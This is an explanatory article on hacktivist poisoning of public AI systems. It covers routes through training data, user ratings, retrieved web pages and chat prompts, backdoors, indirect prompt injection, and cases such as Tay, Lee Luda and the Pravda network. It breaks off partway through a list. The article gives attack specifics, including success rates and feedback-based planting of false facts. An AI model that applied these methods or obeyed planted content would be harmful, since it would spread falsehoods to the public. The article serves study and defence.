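# Hacktivist data poisoning of public AI systems

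## How public AI systems take in what strangers write

Hacktivist data poisoning means planting false, slanted or offensive material, for a political or social cause, where a public AI system will learn from it or read it. It is a form of hacktivism, which is the use or manipulation of computer systems for such a cause, often against the rules of the system's owner. The targets are chatbots, AI summaries above search results and similar products that institutions offer to the public. Some activists want the system to repeat their text publicly, so that its owner looks careless or the system looks biased. Others want to spoil the data that AI companies collect from the web.

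NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that detected computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Today's chatbots take in far more text from strangers than those programs did. Most run on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece is likely to come next. Training on an enormous body of writing sets the model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine those predictions.

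A false claim about a small-town mayor, for example, can get into an AI system's answers through the training data, users' conversations and ratings, a web page the system looks up while answering, or the chat box itself. How far the claim spreads and how long it lasts depend mostly on the route it takes.

### Training data

*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually build a model. They collect text from the web, code repositories and public datasets, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and pre-train the model on what remains. They then fine-tune it on smaller, more targeted datasets before building it into a product.

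Say the crocodile claim starts as a comment under a news article. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and stores copies, first has to fetch that article. Many open training datasets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Software then extracts the readable text from each page and passes it through a curation pipeline, the series of automatic filters that produces the training data.

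Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for exactly this kind of comment. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. When they put test comments into stored copies of such pages (never on live sites), 71.9% came through text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. Multiplied together:

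0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of crawled pages.

That figure is small but not negligible, since Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters the researchers used. It also covers all crawled pages, most of which have no comment section. For a comment already on a crawled page, the last two factors alone give a chance of about 4%. The 3.4% may be too high, since some of those sites will have protection against automated posting that does not show in the stored page. Another developer's filters could also give a quite different result.

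Training datasets are too large for anyone to read by hand, so automated filters check for things like language, length, repetition and general resemblance to good writing, but not whether the text is true. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected the output of a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to AI crawlers. They audited a sample by hand and found defects such as broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public curation pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source code. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's prose passed, depending on the pipeline, and the filters removed the rest because of its format, not its errors. Zhang and colleagues could not test the pipelines that the companies behind the best-known chatbots have built for themselves.

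Correcting a web page may not remove the false text from training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, but that training datasets often use a snapshot, a frozen copy of the site. A false edit captured in the snapshot stays there even after editors fix the live article. Other datasets contain only web addresses, and anyone who buys a lapsed address can change what later users download. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten such datasets, and six adopted checks that reveal an altered file.

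A great many people can add text to the training data, but they have to wait for it to take effect. Zhang and colleagues scanned more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a published training dataset, and found one page of machine-made nonsense that a crawler had collected in early 2025. Somebody still has to train a model on the dataset and release that model, which usually adds months. The effect can last as long as the model stays in service, and longer if developers reuse the dataset.

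The effect of planted text may also fade before a model reaches the public. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data that included planted praise for one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted brand in 52.5% of test pairs when its data was clean, and in 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the data. The fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant shrank this gap from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. The smallest models kept a larger share of the effect. This is mildly reassuring, but 1.3 billion parameters is tiny by commercial standards, and the trend may not continue in larger models. Some developers also have a model rephrase web text before training on it. In the same study, that step removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims, so a claim like the crocodile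 one could survive it.

A poisoned sentence is easiest to remove before training, when a developer who notices it can delete it. But NIST warns that finding poisoned samples in a large corpus may be very difficult. After training, the sentence's influence is spread across the model's parameters, so there is no stored sentence to delete. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the sentence, either from scratch or from an earlier saved version. Developers can also try to adjust the parameters to cancel the sentence's influence, which is called approximate unlearning. This takes less computation but is less certain to work.

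### Conversations and ratings

Companies also train models on what their users type. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves by training on the conversations people have with it, unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* states that sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off by default for business and education customers, and that opting out covers only new conversations. Anyone with a personal account can therefore contribute material, although the company decides what to use.

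When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, the developer can use that rating in training to make approved kinds of answer more likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that ratings can also change what a model presents as fact. Developers had widely regarded ratings as low-risk because they thought ratings mainly shaped tone and manners. In the paper's laboratory experiments, one ordinary user with only prompts and the rating buttons could plant a false fact in a few hundred interactions, and the retrained model then repeated it to everybody.

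The experiments used open models with 7 billion parameters, and in the main ones the poisoned examples made up 10% of a training set of 2,000. One prankster's share of the feedback on a popular chatbot would be vastly smaller. That dilution may not protect anybody, because the absolute number of poisoned items may matter more than their share. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough regardless of the dataset's size, but that result concerns pre-training and may not apply to ratings.

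On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too much. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, one of several changes that may have combined to cause the problem. The Decoder reports that the company rolled the update back after three days. This was an accident, not an attack, but a fact planted through feedback would likewise appear when the company released a version trained on that feedback and disappear when it went back to an older one. If nobody noticed the planted fact, it could remain until later training happened to override it.

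### Pages the system looks up

Many public systems now search the web before they answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks about the mayor, the system runs a search and copies passages from a few of the results into the model's context, which is the text the model processes to produce that answer. The model then writes a reply that draws on those passages. DuckDuckGo says its Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and generates a brief answer, always with a link to one or two sources.

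A false page on a subject that thousands of pages cover has to compete with them for a place in the search results, but one about the mayor of a small town may have no competition. The model then has only that page and whatever it learned in training to rely on.

Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the search tool finds can introduce a claim this way, including on sites with user-generated content such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The claim can appear in the system's answers without any training, as soon as the search index has picked up the page, often within hours or days. It lasts for as long as the page stays up and keeps its place in the results. Someone can remove the claim by deleting or correcting the page, or the search company can demote or block the page. The claim may last a little longer if the index still holds an old copy.

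A planted page can also carry instructions instead of claims, such as an instruction for any AI reading it to change the subject. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and traces it to a basic weakness of language models, which receive their instructions and the material they read as one stream of text with no firm barrier between them. Defences against planted instructions, such as marking retrieved text as untrusted, do nothing about a false claim like "the mayor has a crocodile", because it looks like ordinary content.

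### The chat box

The most direct way to put a sentence into an AI system is to type it into the chat. NIST classes hostile uses of this route as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's own user. If a user tells a chatbot that the mayor keeps a crocodile and then asks for a poem about the mayor's pets, the poem will very likely mention the crocodile. The effect is immediate but normally reaches nobody else. A new chat starts without the sentence, unless the product has a memory feature that carries details between conversations, in which case the user has to clear the memory too.

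The exception is a chatbot that replies in public, for instance on a social network, where everybody sees the text that one person's prompt produces. A screenshot can also make a private chat public, and it can circulate long after the chat has ended. If the company uses the conversation for training, what the person typed also enters the slower route through conversations and ratings.

### Changing the model and changing what it reads

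Training poisoning changes a model's parameters through its training data, so the effect carries over to every product that uses the model, whether or not that product can search the web. The same is true of poisoned ratings. Retrieval poisoning leaves the parameters unchanged, so if the poisoned page is removed, the same model asked the same question no longer reports a crocodile. Press reports often miss this difference and describe any successful stunt as somebody having "trained" or "poisoned" the AI.

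An outsider can often tell whether a chatbot got a false claim from web retrieval or from training by asking again in a fresh chat, with web search and memory turned off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page, but if it persists, it may well be in the model's parameters. One try proves little, because answers vary from run to run and language models also make things up without being poisoned. When a false claim appears in a chatbot's answers the day after someone published it, retrieval is a much more likely explanation than training, since hardly any developer could have collected the page, trained on it and released the result overnight.

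A search tool may find a page this week, and a crawler may copy the same page into an archive next month. Deleting the page stops search tools from reading it, but if the crawler has already copied it, the copy stays in the archive.

### Wrong answers, missing answers

The crocodile is an attack on integrity because it makes the system produce wrong output that suits the attacker. Security specialists distinguish this from an attack on availability, which keeps other people from using a system promptly and consistently, or wastes its resources. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes inputs that leave the answer unchanged but make the model do far more computing than it should.

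Anti-AI activists usually attack availability with a crawler trap, a maze of generated pages that keeps an AI company's crawler busy. Zhang and colleagues ran one on their own machine next to an ordinary site with pages of similar size and the same number of links. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests, but it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit in the trap when they stopped it at 1,500 requests. Crawler traps can also put junk into training data. The page of nonsense found in FineWeb came from one.

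Poisoning attacks also differ in how much of a system's behaviour they are meant to change. Targeted poisoning is meant to change how a model responds to particular questions or subjects, such as one mayor. General poisoning (Kiribuchi and colleagues call it untargeted) is meant to make the model worse at everything, for example by filling its training data with faulty code. A backdoor is a special case of targeted poisoning in which the trained behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model seems normal to anyone who does not know the trigger.

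General poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, is harder than targeted poisoning. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, while very small amounts of deliberately chosen material can produce specific mistakes. General poisoning is also easier to notice, because it lowers the model's scores on its developer's routine tests. A targeted change may not affect those scores. When Hillel and colleagues put false facts directly into the feedback data to see how far the effect could go, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a test of general knowledge went from 63.2% to 62.9%.

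| Route | Who can write to it | When the effect appears | How long it lasts | What removes it | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text is on a page that crawlers copy | When a model trained on it comes out, usually after months | As long as that model is in service, or longer if developers reuse the dataset | Deletion before training; afterwards retraining or, less surely, unlearning | Yes |
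| Conversations and ratings | Users whose chats or ratings the company uses for training | With the next version trained on them | Until a rollback or a later round of training | Return to an earlier version, or retraining without the suspect feedback | Yes |
| Pages looked up while answering | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the search tool finds | Often within hours or days | While the page stays up and keeps its place in the results | Deleting, correcting, demoting or blocking the page | No |
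| The chat box | The user of that chat | At once | For that conversation, or longer with a memory feature | A new chat and a cleared memory | No |

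## What counts as hacktivist poisoning

A page claiming that the mayor keeps a crocodile could come from a protester, a rival's publicity agency, a foreign government or a bored teenager. A search tool treats the page the same way whoever wrote it, so the route a claim takes cannot show whether the person who planted it was a hacktivist. An act counts as hacktivist data poisoning when it meets four conditions:

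1. The actor uses false, slanted or offensive material to change what an AI system learns or reads.
2. The system serves the general public.
3. The actor's motive is political, or is to criticise AI or the people who run it.
4. The actor wants people to notice what went wrong.

This is a working definition, not a legal one. Each condition leaves out something that looks a lot like hacktivist poisoning.

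### An attack that poisoned nothing

In November 2023 a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for outages of ChatGPT. It complained that OpenAI was an American company and that the chatbot had a "general biasness towards Israel and against Palestine", according to Security Affairs' *DDoS attack leads to significant disruption in ChatGPT services*. In December the group claimed another outage, which lasted about 40 minutes. It demanded that OpenAI fire Tal Broda, a manager who had posted in support of Israel, and that ChatGPT stop having "dehumanizing views of Palestinians", according to Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* (2023).

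The motive was political, at least on its face, the target served the public, and the group plainly wanted attention. But the attack didn't change anything ChatGPT learned or read. Bitdefender quotes OpenAI's status page, which attributed the November outages to traffic that looked like a DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack. Such an attack floods a service with requests so that it can't answer its real users. When the flood stops, the model still has the same parameters and any bias it had before. This was hacktivism against the service's availability, so it fails the first condition.

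### Tip lines

In March 2023 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, opened an online form for complaints about gender-affirming care. Activists on social media urged people to fill it with junk. KCUR's *Missouri Attorney General took down a form about transgender people* (2023) reports thousands of responses, including fake stories and the script of *Bee Movie*. Some people wrote programs to submit the form automatically. Social media users had targeted a Texas anti-abortion group's website in a similar way in 2021, and TikTok users had done the same to a Virginia government email address in 2022.

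These floods put false material into an official system for a political cause, but KCUR does not report that any AI sorted the Missouri responses. In February 2025, US federal workers had to email a list of their week's achievements, and members of the public flooded that inbox too, according to the Daily Dot. It is also unclear whether AI read the workers' emails. NBC Bay Area cited three sources who said the replies would go into a language model, but Elon Musk denied it, writing "No LLM needed here", The Independent reported.

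At least one tip line now uses AI. The US Department of Homeland Security's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in its 2025 inventory of AI uses, describes a language model that has processed web tips to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since May 2, 2025. The model writes a short summary of each tip and recommends a category for the case. The department uses commercial models and has not trained them further on its own data, so a false tip does not change the model. A false tip should affect only the summary and category for that tip, which an analyst sees but the public does not.

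A false tip to ICE therefore fails the second condition, even though a model processes it. This excludes potentially serious attacks, since a campaign that caused such a tool to misfile genuine tips could do more harm than one that produced an embarrassing chatbot answer. But it would affect an agency's internal work, and outsiders could not check the effect by asking the system a question.

### Protest or brand campaign

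Companies also plant material for chatbots. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators said companies were using the community to influence AI search.

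Marketers use the terms AI-engine optimisation and generative engine optimisation (GEO) for changing web content so that AI systems are more likely to cite it or draw on it. The second name comes from *GEO* (2023), in which Aggarwal and colleagues gave a language model the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of them and measured how much of the answer the model attributed to it. They reported visibility gains of up to 40%.

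Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, traces that figure mainly to one technique, adding quotations. It raised the page's share of the answer, with earlier passages counting for more, from 19.3% to 27.2%, or about 41% in relative terms. But the experimenters had already put the page in front of the model. On the open web, a page has to get that far first, and Martinez writes its chance of a citation as a product:

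P(citation) = P(the system searches) × P(it retrieves the page, if it searches) × P(it cites the page, if it retrieves it)

In one study Martinez reviews, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of trials, so no page could be cited in more than 42.2% of them. Rewriting a page can also raise the last factor while lowering the one before it. In a test that included the search stage, optimising only the body text of pages reduced their final citations by about 6%. No technique in the survey had a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether AI systems find a page. The same formula applies to a protester's page.

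*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) reports on a Reddit community that plants absurd stories for AI systems to repeat. In the article, Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, compared the two practices, saying that depending on your perspective, "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign."

This describes the mechanism correctly, but whether a brand campaign is poisoning depends on what it publishes. Martinez offers four tests: the facts must remain true, the evidence must be verifiable, the page must contain no hidden commands to the model, and the publisher must disclose its commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. A company can add a sourced statistic to its product page and pass these tests. Inventing customer testimonials would fail them, and it seems fair to call that poisoning. Microsoft already calls one marketing technique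 "AI recommendation poisoning", according to Computerworld's *Companies are using 'Summarize with AI' to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026).

An invented testimonial for peptides and an invented news story planted as a protest both fail Martinez's tests. Only the news story meets the third condition, because selling peptides is not a political cause. The difference is more than a matter of perspective, because a person's motive is a fact about that person even if nobody else can discover it.

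The motive need not involve a party or a movement. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who published a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the title, that speed suggests the chatbots retrieved the page rather than trained on it. The stunt counts as criticism, though a mild case, if its purpose was to show how easily these systems accept nonsense. Trolling purely for amusement does not count, which may exclude some of the users who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016.

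### Propaganda that depends on secrecy

State propagandists can meet the first three conditions. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed mainly at AI systems, not human readers. Its researchers call this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). However, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they wrote only of a "potential intent".

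In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, spoke to Russian officials about spreading Russian narratives and said "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. His remark is good evidence that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but weaker evidence about the Pravda network's purpose.

The leaked "Project 2026" documents, which Bloomberg reviewed, are more explicit. They come from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow organisation under US, UK and EU sanctions. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026) summarises the plans, which included fake think tanks, a Wikipedia-style site for Armenia with pro-Kremlin passages in its most-read pages, and a German operation with hundreds of thousands of web pages. Bloomberg also reported a target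 of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles.

These are plans and targets, which a contractor has reason to make sound impressive, and they do not show that any chatbot's answers changed. But some of the websites did exist. Bloomberg's reporters found three that carried pages copied from Wikipedia, and the sites' internet provider suspended them on June 9, 2026, two days after Armenia's election.

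The propagandist and the hacktivist both want people to read the planted text, but the propagandist needs them to believe it. An Armenian encyclopedia loses its value to the Kremlin once readers learn who wrote it, while a hacktivist's stunt has little point unless somebody eventually recognises the answer as absurd, offensive or planted. Other governments work covertly too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank. An advertising firm built its website with nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government, and the site published more than half a million words in nine days without a byline. The magazine's columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, objects to calling such work "generative engine optimization" because the phrase hides the damage.

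The fourth condition fits protests against AI training less neatly, because the poisoned data works best if nobody spots it. This is true of the images that Nightshade alters to mislead the models that train on them, and of the faulty text from a service called Poison Fountain or from a crawler trap. But the people behind these tools publicise the protest and want AI companies to notice the cost, which is enough to meet the condition. Someone who corrupts a dataset and never tells anybody has committed sabotage, perhaps for political reasons, but has not made a public protest.

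### Exposing, embarrassing and damaging

Acts that meet all four conditions can have different aims. The activist may want to expose a bias, embarrass an institution or damage the technology. People often confuse these aims, partly because one screenshot can seem to achieve all three.

To expose a bias, an activist has to show that it was in the system before anyone interfered. Planting text makes this harder, because the system's answers may reflect the planted text instead. An audit avoids that problem because it measures how the system behaves without changing its data, and the activist succeeds if the company then corrects the bias.

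Embarrassing an institution takes much less. One bad answer from a well-known company's system may be enough, even if the system gives it only once in a hundred tries. The news story will remain even if the company corrects the answer the same day.

A hacktivist who wants to damage the technology tries to make models worse or more expensive to build, and fails if the damage is quickly corrected. A false page that an AI search tool repeats for a day does little for this aim, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Corrupted training data might do more, even if no user ever notices a particular wrong answer.

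An activist's method does not always suit the stated aim. Anonymous Sudan wrote that the bias in ChatGPT "has to be fixed". Taking the service offline could embarrass OpenAI and cost it money, but it could not expose or correct a bias.

### Whose motive?

Anonymous Sudan also shows how hard it is to establish a motive, even for a group that issued public statements. Cloudflare's *Inside LameDuck* (2024) counts more than 35,000 attacks by the group in about a year and says the group sold its attack service to possibly more than 100 customers, which makes its own attacks hard to tell from theirs. Krebs on Security (2024) reports a price of $500 an hour for shutting down internet providers in a chosen country. The group also demanded $1 million from Microsoft to stop attacking it, and $30,000 in Bitcoin from a fan-fiction site.

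Some researchers suspected the group was a front for the Russian state. US prosecutors then charged two Sudanese brothers with running it. Cloudflare says the charges do not rule out Russian involvement, given the group's pro-Russian messages and choice of targets. The attacks on OpenAI may have been a protest, an advertisement for a criminal business, or both.

An anonymous crowd is harder still to classify because its members may not share a motive. Bailey's office said that "far-left activists" had tried to hack the Missouri form. KBIA's *Instead of complaints, Bailey's trans tip line flooded with pro-trans support* (2024) describes records from the tip line's first 48 hours, which contain no evidence of hacking. Most of the early replies defended gender-affirming care, praised the clinic under investigation or complained about Bailey. The mother of a transgender 17-year-old wrote that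 Bailey was trying to bully her family. Another reply began with the *Bee Movie* script and ran to more than 2,800 pages. The records stop about a month before the form closed, so they provide no evidence of why later participants joined.

The organisers' motives are easier to judge than those of each person who pasted in a film script, because the organisers gave political reasons. Alejandra Caraballo, a clinical instructor at Harvard Law School whose post about the form reached 1.2 million people, told KCUR that people might use it to report any transgender person to the government. A Texas activist group said it knew of people the authorities had investigated after submissions to similar forms.

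It is probably most practical to classify a campaign by what its organisers said and did, and to leave the motives of individual participants open. Useful evidence includes what the organisers announced beforehand, what they demanded, who paid them and whether they later admitted planting the data. None of it is conclusive, because a company or government can pose as activists.

### Defining poisoning by its effects

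A definition based only on effects would avoid these problems by counting any case in which outside material made a public AI system give a false answer, regardless of who wrote the material or why. Researchers could compare protesters, peptide sellers and the Pravda network on one scale. The definition would also suit engineers, who need to find and block false pages whatever the author's politics, and users, who are misled either way.

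But the effects are hard to measure. A report for the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. The peer-reviewed audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots in April 2025 and found a rate of 5% (21 of 416 answers). It criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The audit itself used only 13 prompts, so neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter these claims.

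The audit also shows why a false answer is weak evidence of poisoning. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, all in response to the ten narrower prompts. The other three prompts concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited a Pravda site. The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, which are subjects with few reliable sources, and find little evidence of deliberate grooming.

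That conclusion goes a little too far. A data void explains why an AI system repeats a false page, but not why somebody published it. Little is written about the small-town mayor either, but the crocodile story was still planted. The researchers acknowledge that people may sometimes create data voids on purpose. Their results suggest that the Pravda network had little influence on well-covered subjects, but they cannot establish what its operators intended, and a definition based on effects would leave intent out.

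A definition based on effects alone would also miss every attempt that failed, including any Project 2026 site that went offline before a chatbot cited it. And it would include people who never had an AI system in mind. In January 2025, a satirical account on X joked that ICE had paused its hotline because 90% of callers were reporting Elon Musk. The story spread widely enough that PolitiFact checked it and found no evidence for it. If a chatbot had repeated the joke as news, the satirist would have counted as a poisoner under this definition.

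## Making a chatbot embarrass its owner in conversation

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The company took it offline about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets later because some of the tweets were racist, sexist or antisemitic. Reports on later chatbot scandals still mention Tay, usually as an AI that internet users taught to hate. Some of the offensive tweets probably did result from what users taught it, but Microsoft has not published enough to show how many.

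### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the style of a 19-year-old woman. The company already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company wanted to find out whether a similar AI would appeal to people in a very different culture. It filtered Tay's output, ran user studies and stress-tested the bot before launch. On some sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police, Tay gave safe, prepared answers.

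Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

Some users immediately began sending Tay abuse, and it was soon posting abuse too. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer. Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute, far too many for anyone to check in advance. Microsoft deleted offensive tweets and then suspended the account.

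Microsoft first said, on Thursday, that users had made a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability. He also accepted full responsibility for failing to foresee it. Microsoft did not identify the vulnerability in either statement.

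Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on March 30 while testing it. The bot posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck, repeating one sentence several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

### Repeated tweets and generated ones

Tay did not have to learn the content of many of its offensive tweets, because it would repeat a sentence if a user asked it to. Anybody could write a slogan and have it appear on Microsoft's account. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built this function in or Tay picked it up from conversations.

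Other tweets were not copies, such as Tay's reply "It was made up" when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened. Tay may have learned this from other users' tweets that day or from data that Microsoft had collected before the launch, or it may have produced a stock phrase that would fit almost any question about whether something happened. The reply was a result of the attack only if Tay learned it from users' tweets that day. Finding out would require knowing how Tay answered the same question before the abuse began, or having Microsoft's records of what changed between then and the reply. Microsoft's account of the incident contains neither.

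The evidence that Tay learned while it was running is decent but indirect. *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, says that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model, and Ingram called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning". According to eWeek, Tay began by parroting users and later generated charged tweets of its own, as one would expect of a bot that was learning. But none of these accounts explains the mechanism. Even the website's promise is ambiguous, because it also said the experience would become "more personalized for you", which might mean only that Tay stored details about each user.

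Microsoft's own statements suggest different explanations. The phrase "commenting skills" sounds like a reference to the repeat function, but Microsoft wrote in Friday's apology that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which sounds more like learning.

### Was Tay poisoned, and was it a protest?

If Tay learned abuse from some users and then posted it to others, those users poisoned its training, and did so in hours instead of the usual months. The tweets in which Tay repeated a user's words came from what NIST calls direct prompting attacks, which didn't have to change how Tay responded to the next user. They embarrassed Microsoft because Tay published its replies. Both kinds of attack probably happened, in unknown proportions, so "Twitter taught Tay to be racist" is a reasonable guess about some of the tweets and wrong about many others.

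The attackers' motives are no clearer. In *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*, an article about a later Korean chatbot, Choi says the people who deliberately indoctrinated Tay included white supremacists and misogynists from anonymous forums. The content of the tweets does not reveal the attackers' aim. A committed white supremacist might well see Holocaust denial on a Microsoft account as a political success, but somebody who merely wanted to shock people would have picked the same material. No known organiser made a demand or explained the attack afterwards.

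Late in the day Tay posted several nearly identical tweets in favour of gender equality, which led some observers to suspect that Microsoft's staff were editing its output. Users objected under the hashtag #JusticeForTay, the only clear protest in the affair. The attack itself embarrassed Microsoft, and some participants held extreme political views, but that isn't enough to call it hacktivism.

### Coca-Cola and *Mein Kampf*

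Gawker, an American news and gossip site, was much more open about its reasons when it manipulated a Coca-Cola advertising campaign in February 2015. The campaign began with a Super Bowl advertisement and invited people to reply to negative tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappy. Software then rearranged each negative tweet's text into a cheerful picture, such as a palm tree in sunglasses, and Coca-Cola's account posted it.

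Caity Weaver, a Gawker writer, submitted a white nationalist slogan to Coca-Cola's Twitter campaign, and Coca-Cola's account posted it in the shape of a dog. Her colleague Adam Pash then built a bot that sent in the opening of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* line by line. The account posted the lines for a couple of hours on a Tuesday morning, then stopped responding, and the company had suspended the campaign by Wednesday, according to The Guardian's *Coca-Cola pulls Twitter campaign after it was tricked into quoting Mein Kampf* (2015).

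The Guardian and Gayle (2015), in *Coca-Cola pulls ad campaign after Mein Kampf stunt*, both say that Gawker noticed the slogan in a response from the campaign. Their accounts suggest that Coca-Cola was already publishing racist slogans before Gawker got involved. Max Read, who wrote Gawker's post about the stunt, says that Weaver sent the slogan as an experiment. Read was writing eight years later and admits that his memory of the order of events is hazy, but he quotes the original post, which also said that Gawker had asked for the tweet.

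Read says Gawker did the stunt mainly because it was funny. The second reason, a political criticism of advertising, was that the campaign was condescending and came from a "corrosive commercial value system", so Gawker felt some obligation to insult it back.

However, the software only changed the shape of what people sent. It did not learn anything or compose any text, so there was no AI to poison, and the stunt was very similar to the repeated tweets on Tay's account. Coca-Cola published strangers' words under its own name without an adequate filter. The New England Patriots, an American football team, had already apologised for a similar incident the previous November, after somebody tricked a bot into posting a racial slur from the team's account.

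Coca-Cola told the trade magazine Adweek, without apologising, that building a bot to spread hate was a perfect example of the negativity its campaign was meant to address. Read recalls that the advertising press, many people on Twitter and Gawker's own advertising staff were angry with the site. Because it was obvious who had chosen the text, much of the embarrassment fell on the people who had planned the stunt.

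### The users who "trained" Lee Luda

Lee Luda, called Iruda in some English-language reports, was a chatbot from the Seoul startup Scatter Lab. It had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and chatted privately with users on Facebook Messenger. It attracted more than 750,000 users between its launch on December 23, 2020 and January 11, 2021, when Scatter Lab suspended it, according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021). The company had trained it on data from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. According to Yonhap, the data consisted of 10 billion conversations, mostly between young couples, which Scatter Lab had obtained through a relationship-analysis app.

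Users of male-dominated forums exchanged guides to getting sexual replies out of Luda. Some boasted that they had trained it to talk that way, according to *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021).

Users' conversations had probably not changed Luda, at least not the model that everybody used. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, told reporters that Luda would not learn from conversations immediately, and that human labellers would first mark what was acceptable. Tay, by contrast, seemed to have learned "without intermediate steps", Kim said, though Kim did not know exactly how Microsoft had trained it. Kim was defending a product under attack, but the dates support the claim. According to Buaeri, in *AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy*, Kim said on January 8 that the first results of further training would arrive within the first quarter of the year,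 and Luda went offline three days later.

The boasts may still have been partly true of the users' own chats. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* notes that Luda remembered details from earlier conversations. A persistent user could therefore have made Luda stay sexual in their own later chats without affecting anyone else's.

Manipulation had much less to do with Luda's hateful remarks. When users simply asked what it thought of lesbians, it expressed disgust. It gave similar answers about Black people and subway seats reserved for pregnant women. If the model had not yet learned from its users, this hostility must have come from Scatter Lab's own data and training, although one hostile answer isn't enough to tell how biased a system is.

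Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, looked at what users were trying to do. They classified 639 screenshots of Luda chats that people had posted on one Korean forum between January 1 and 8, 2021:

- In 49% of the chats the user was not testing Luda at all.
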